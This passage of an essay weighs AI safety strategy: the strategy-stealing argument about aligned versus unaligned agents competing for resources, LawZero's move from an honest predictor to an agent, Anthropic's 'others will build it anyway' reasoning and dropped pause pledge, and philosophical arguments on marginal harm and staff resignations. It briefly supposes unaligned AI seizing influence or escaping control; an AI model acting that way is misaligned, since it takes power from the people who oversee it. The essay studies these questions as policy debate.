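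The case for aligned agents often depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a mathematical argument that the second player in some symmetrical games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano suggests that competition for influence over the future is roughly similar. If aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned one controls 1%, the aligned AIs can divide into 99 equal groups that each copy what the unaligned one does. They should end up with about 99% of the influence. On this assumption, safe developers would not need to stop every dangerous agent, as long as they started with most of the resources.

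Critics doubt that aligned AIs could copy so freely. An unaligned AI can pursue one fixed goal, whereas an aligned one has to gain influence that people can use for purposes they haven't chosen yet. It also has to respect what its users want now, and they may reject a good strategy because they don't understand it.

Even a modest handicap in growth can eventually erase a large lead. Suppose that aligned agents start with 90% of the resources and double them every year, while unaligned agents triple theirs. The two sides are equal after a little over five years. If a lower alignment tax let aligned agents multiply their resources by 2.5 each year, they would keep their lead for twelve years. People acting on a predictor's advice might multiply theirs by only 1.5 each year, and they would lose their lead in about three years.

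The assumption also concerns shares of influence, which may not matter much if destruction is easy. A group with 1% of the resources might release a pathogen that kills most people, and copying that strategy would protect nobody. Aligned agents would therefore need good defences as well as most of the resources, and some parts of those defences, such as vaccine trials, would be slow even for them.

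### Whether LawZero has changed its position

LawZero's plan to build an agent from the predictor would recover some of these advantages. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained the idea better, because he had focused on predictors that people could use as "safe oracles". Nine to twelve months before the interview, Wiblin had understood the lack of agency to be the core of the proposal.

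The substance of the plan has also changed. In 2025 the predictor was supposed to help find out whether a safe superintelligent agent was possible, but by 2026 Bengio was designing an agent. He has abandoned the idea that a non-agentic system could replace agents for most customers, which critics were right to reject. He has kept the idea that an honest predictor without goals is the safest foundation for later systems.

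If the agent works, LawZero will no longer have to explain why customers would accept a system that only gives advice. It will be in the same position as everyone else who works on alignment, because its agent could compete with dangerous ones and help defend against them but would not stop anyone from building them. LawZero would also have given up some of the simplicity that made the predictor's safety case attractive.

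### "Others will build it anyway"

AI companies argue that their own risky systems add little danger because others will build dangerous agents anyway, which is also the objection's premise. Both arguments assume that one developer's choice hardly affects what other developers do.

Anthropic calls its decision to build advanced AI a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have companies that care about safety at the frontier. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted this passage while criticising the company's military work. In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes a "race to the top", in which the company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. He says this works far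 better when the company is at the frontier.

This theory faced a severe test in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The first version of the policy had included that promise, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

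Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

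Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not. The first condition will rarely hold while several companies are within months of one another, and the second fails if even one competitor with such a model is reckless. Better verification would make these promises more valuable because Anthropic could then find out when the conditions were met.

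According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it had no plan to release an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, but it was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from the public does not rule out theft or an accident inside the company.

Critics argue that Anthropic's reasoning helps to create the race it describes. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that AI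 companies in general were retreating from their pledges. If Anthropic's good example influenced its rivals, as Amodei believes, its bad example presumably does too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", and the belief that rivals will never stop could be self-fulfilling too.

A rough calculation shows how much influence over other developers Anthropic's case requires. If seven developers each have a 5% chance of building a dangerous agent, Anthropic's departure would lower the overall chance from 30% to about 26%, provided the others did not change. Leaving would increase the overall risk only if it raised each remaining developer's chance above 5.8%, or above 5.3% if Anthropic is more careful than the rest and has only a 2% chance of its own. So Anthropic does not need much influence to justify its presence, but it does have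 to make the others more careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra competitor usually makes the others less careful, and nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than Anthropic's good influence.

The dispute became much more public in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape control. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also complain that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed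 within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

The statement is a reasonable challenge to Anthropic's reputation, but it does not settle whether the world would be safer without the company. Its signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and they are unlikely to agree on what should happen instead. Amodei answers such criticism by listing things Anthropic did for safety at its own expense, including supporting a Californian safety law and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. These sacrifices are stronger evidence of good intentions than they are that staying at the frontier reduces the total risk.

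### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A typical case is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover observes that most people do not take the excuse very seriously in shocking cases, but that it is hard to rebut if only consequences count.

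According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepts that an act that changes nothing is not wrong, but he thinks people claim far too often that their acts change nothing. Some assume that addressing a small part of a problem has only a small effect. A donation that saves one person from a famine does not end the famine, but it matters enormously to that person. Others overlook what Glover calls spirals, in which an act influences what people do next. For example, a vote for a losing party may help it survive until the next election.

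In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any single bandit did, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm, which is as bad as stealing one whole lunch.

A catastrophe caused by AI is different, because one dangerous agent may be enough and a second might add nothing. Glover does not divide up the harm in cases with a sharp threshold like this. If fifty developers each have a 5% chance of building a dangerous agent, removing one developer lowers the 92% chance that at least one such agent is built by only 0.4 points, whereas an equal share of that chance would be 1.8 points. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that people who judge acts by their consequences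 may therefore be unable to condemn any single act, even though the acts together have terrible results. His solution is that somebody's act must trigger the harm, and since nobody knows whose it will be, each person should count the chance of triggering it. This gives every developer some reason to stop, but the reason can be much weaker than an equal share of the harm would suggest.

Anthropic's policy allows similar reasoning. The company may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's, which it calls marginal risk analysis. It must then explain how its models compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major part in the decision, both the board and an independent trust must approve. These are sensible precautions, but all fifty developers could follow them, each correctly report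 a tiny marginal risk, and together still be very likely to produce a dangerous agent. Only a rule binding all of them would solve this problem.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Individual employees face the same question. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published the following month, Bengio (2026) asked others to resign too. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try only to make their own work as safe as possible.

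Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay at an AI company, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their safety work sometimes gives way to work that makes the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that America must build self-improving AI before China and that each company must build it before the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to do so safely. He wants people who leave to consider projects like LawZero, so he has an interest in the advice, which he does not hide.

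Whether a particular person should leave depends partly on who would take over the job. Derek Parfit gave an example in 1984. Rescuing a hundred trapped miners takes four people, and a fifth is willing to help. If you join the first three, your equal share of the credit is 25 lives. If you go elsewhere, you can save ten other people by yourself, and the fifth person will take your place. You should go elsewhere, because 110 people then survive instead of 100.

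Suppose a safety researcher does 10 units of useful work a year at a company, and a replacement would do 8. Staying then adds only 2 units, so an otherwise unfilled job at a nonprofit is better if the researcher can do more than 2 units there. If the company would not replace the researcher, staying adds 10. Bengio's advice is therefore strongest for people a company could easily replace, and weakest for someone with unusual influence over whether a model is released. Resignations can also have wider effects, as in Glover's spirals. Coxon's resignation helped prompt Bengio's letter, which may prompt more resignations.

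Some philosophers think this arithmetic leaves out something important. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who is offered a job developing weapons he abhors, which a more enthusiastic chemist will take if he refuses. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people are not just instruments for producing the best total result. Similarly, an employee who thinks the whole project is wrong may reasonably leave, even if leaving does not reduce the danger. But this argument would justify only the decision to leave, and would not show that it made anyone else safer.

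### When "not sufficient" means "not worth doing"

It is a mistake to dismiss a measure just because it cannot solve the whole problem. Suppose a treaty limiting agents requires political will, reliable verification and a safe alternative, and that these have independent chances of 20%, 50% and 40%. The chance of getting all three is 4%. Raising the chance of a safe alternative to 60% raises the chance of getting all three to 6%, even though the alternative could not produce a treaty by itself. The same mistaken reasoning would also rule out better verification and campaigns to change politicians' minds.

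The inference does hold if another necessary part is certain to be missing. An engineer who knows there will never be money for the second half of a bridge should not build the first. If there were no chance of political will, a safe alternative would contribute nothing to the treaty, and its supporters would have to justify it by its other uses. A company's three-month pause would also be useless if a safe method needed ten years of research and nobody else slowed down or used the time.

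The objection does not clearly defeat Scientist AI, because a guardrail could prevent some accidents without a treaty. It might defeat an alignment method that made AI systems prohibitively expensive or much less capable, if no government would ever require the method and no customer would pay for it. It is therefore fair to raise the objection against any safety project, and the project's supporters should be able to name who would behave differently, or suffer less harm, if it succeeded.
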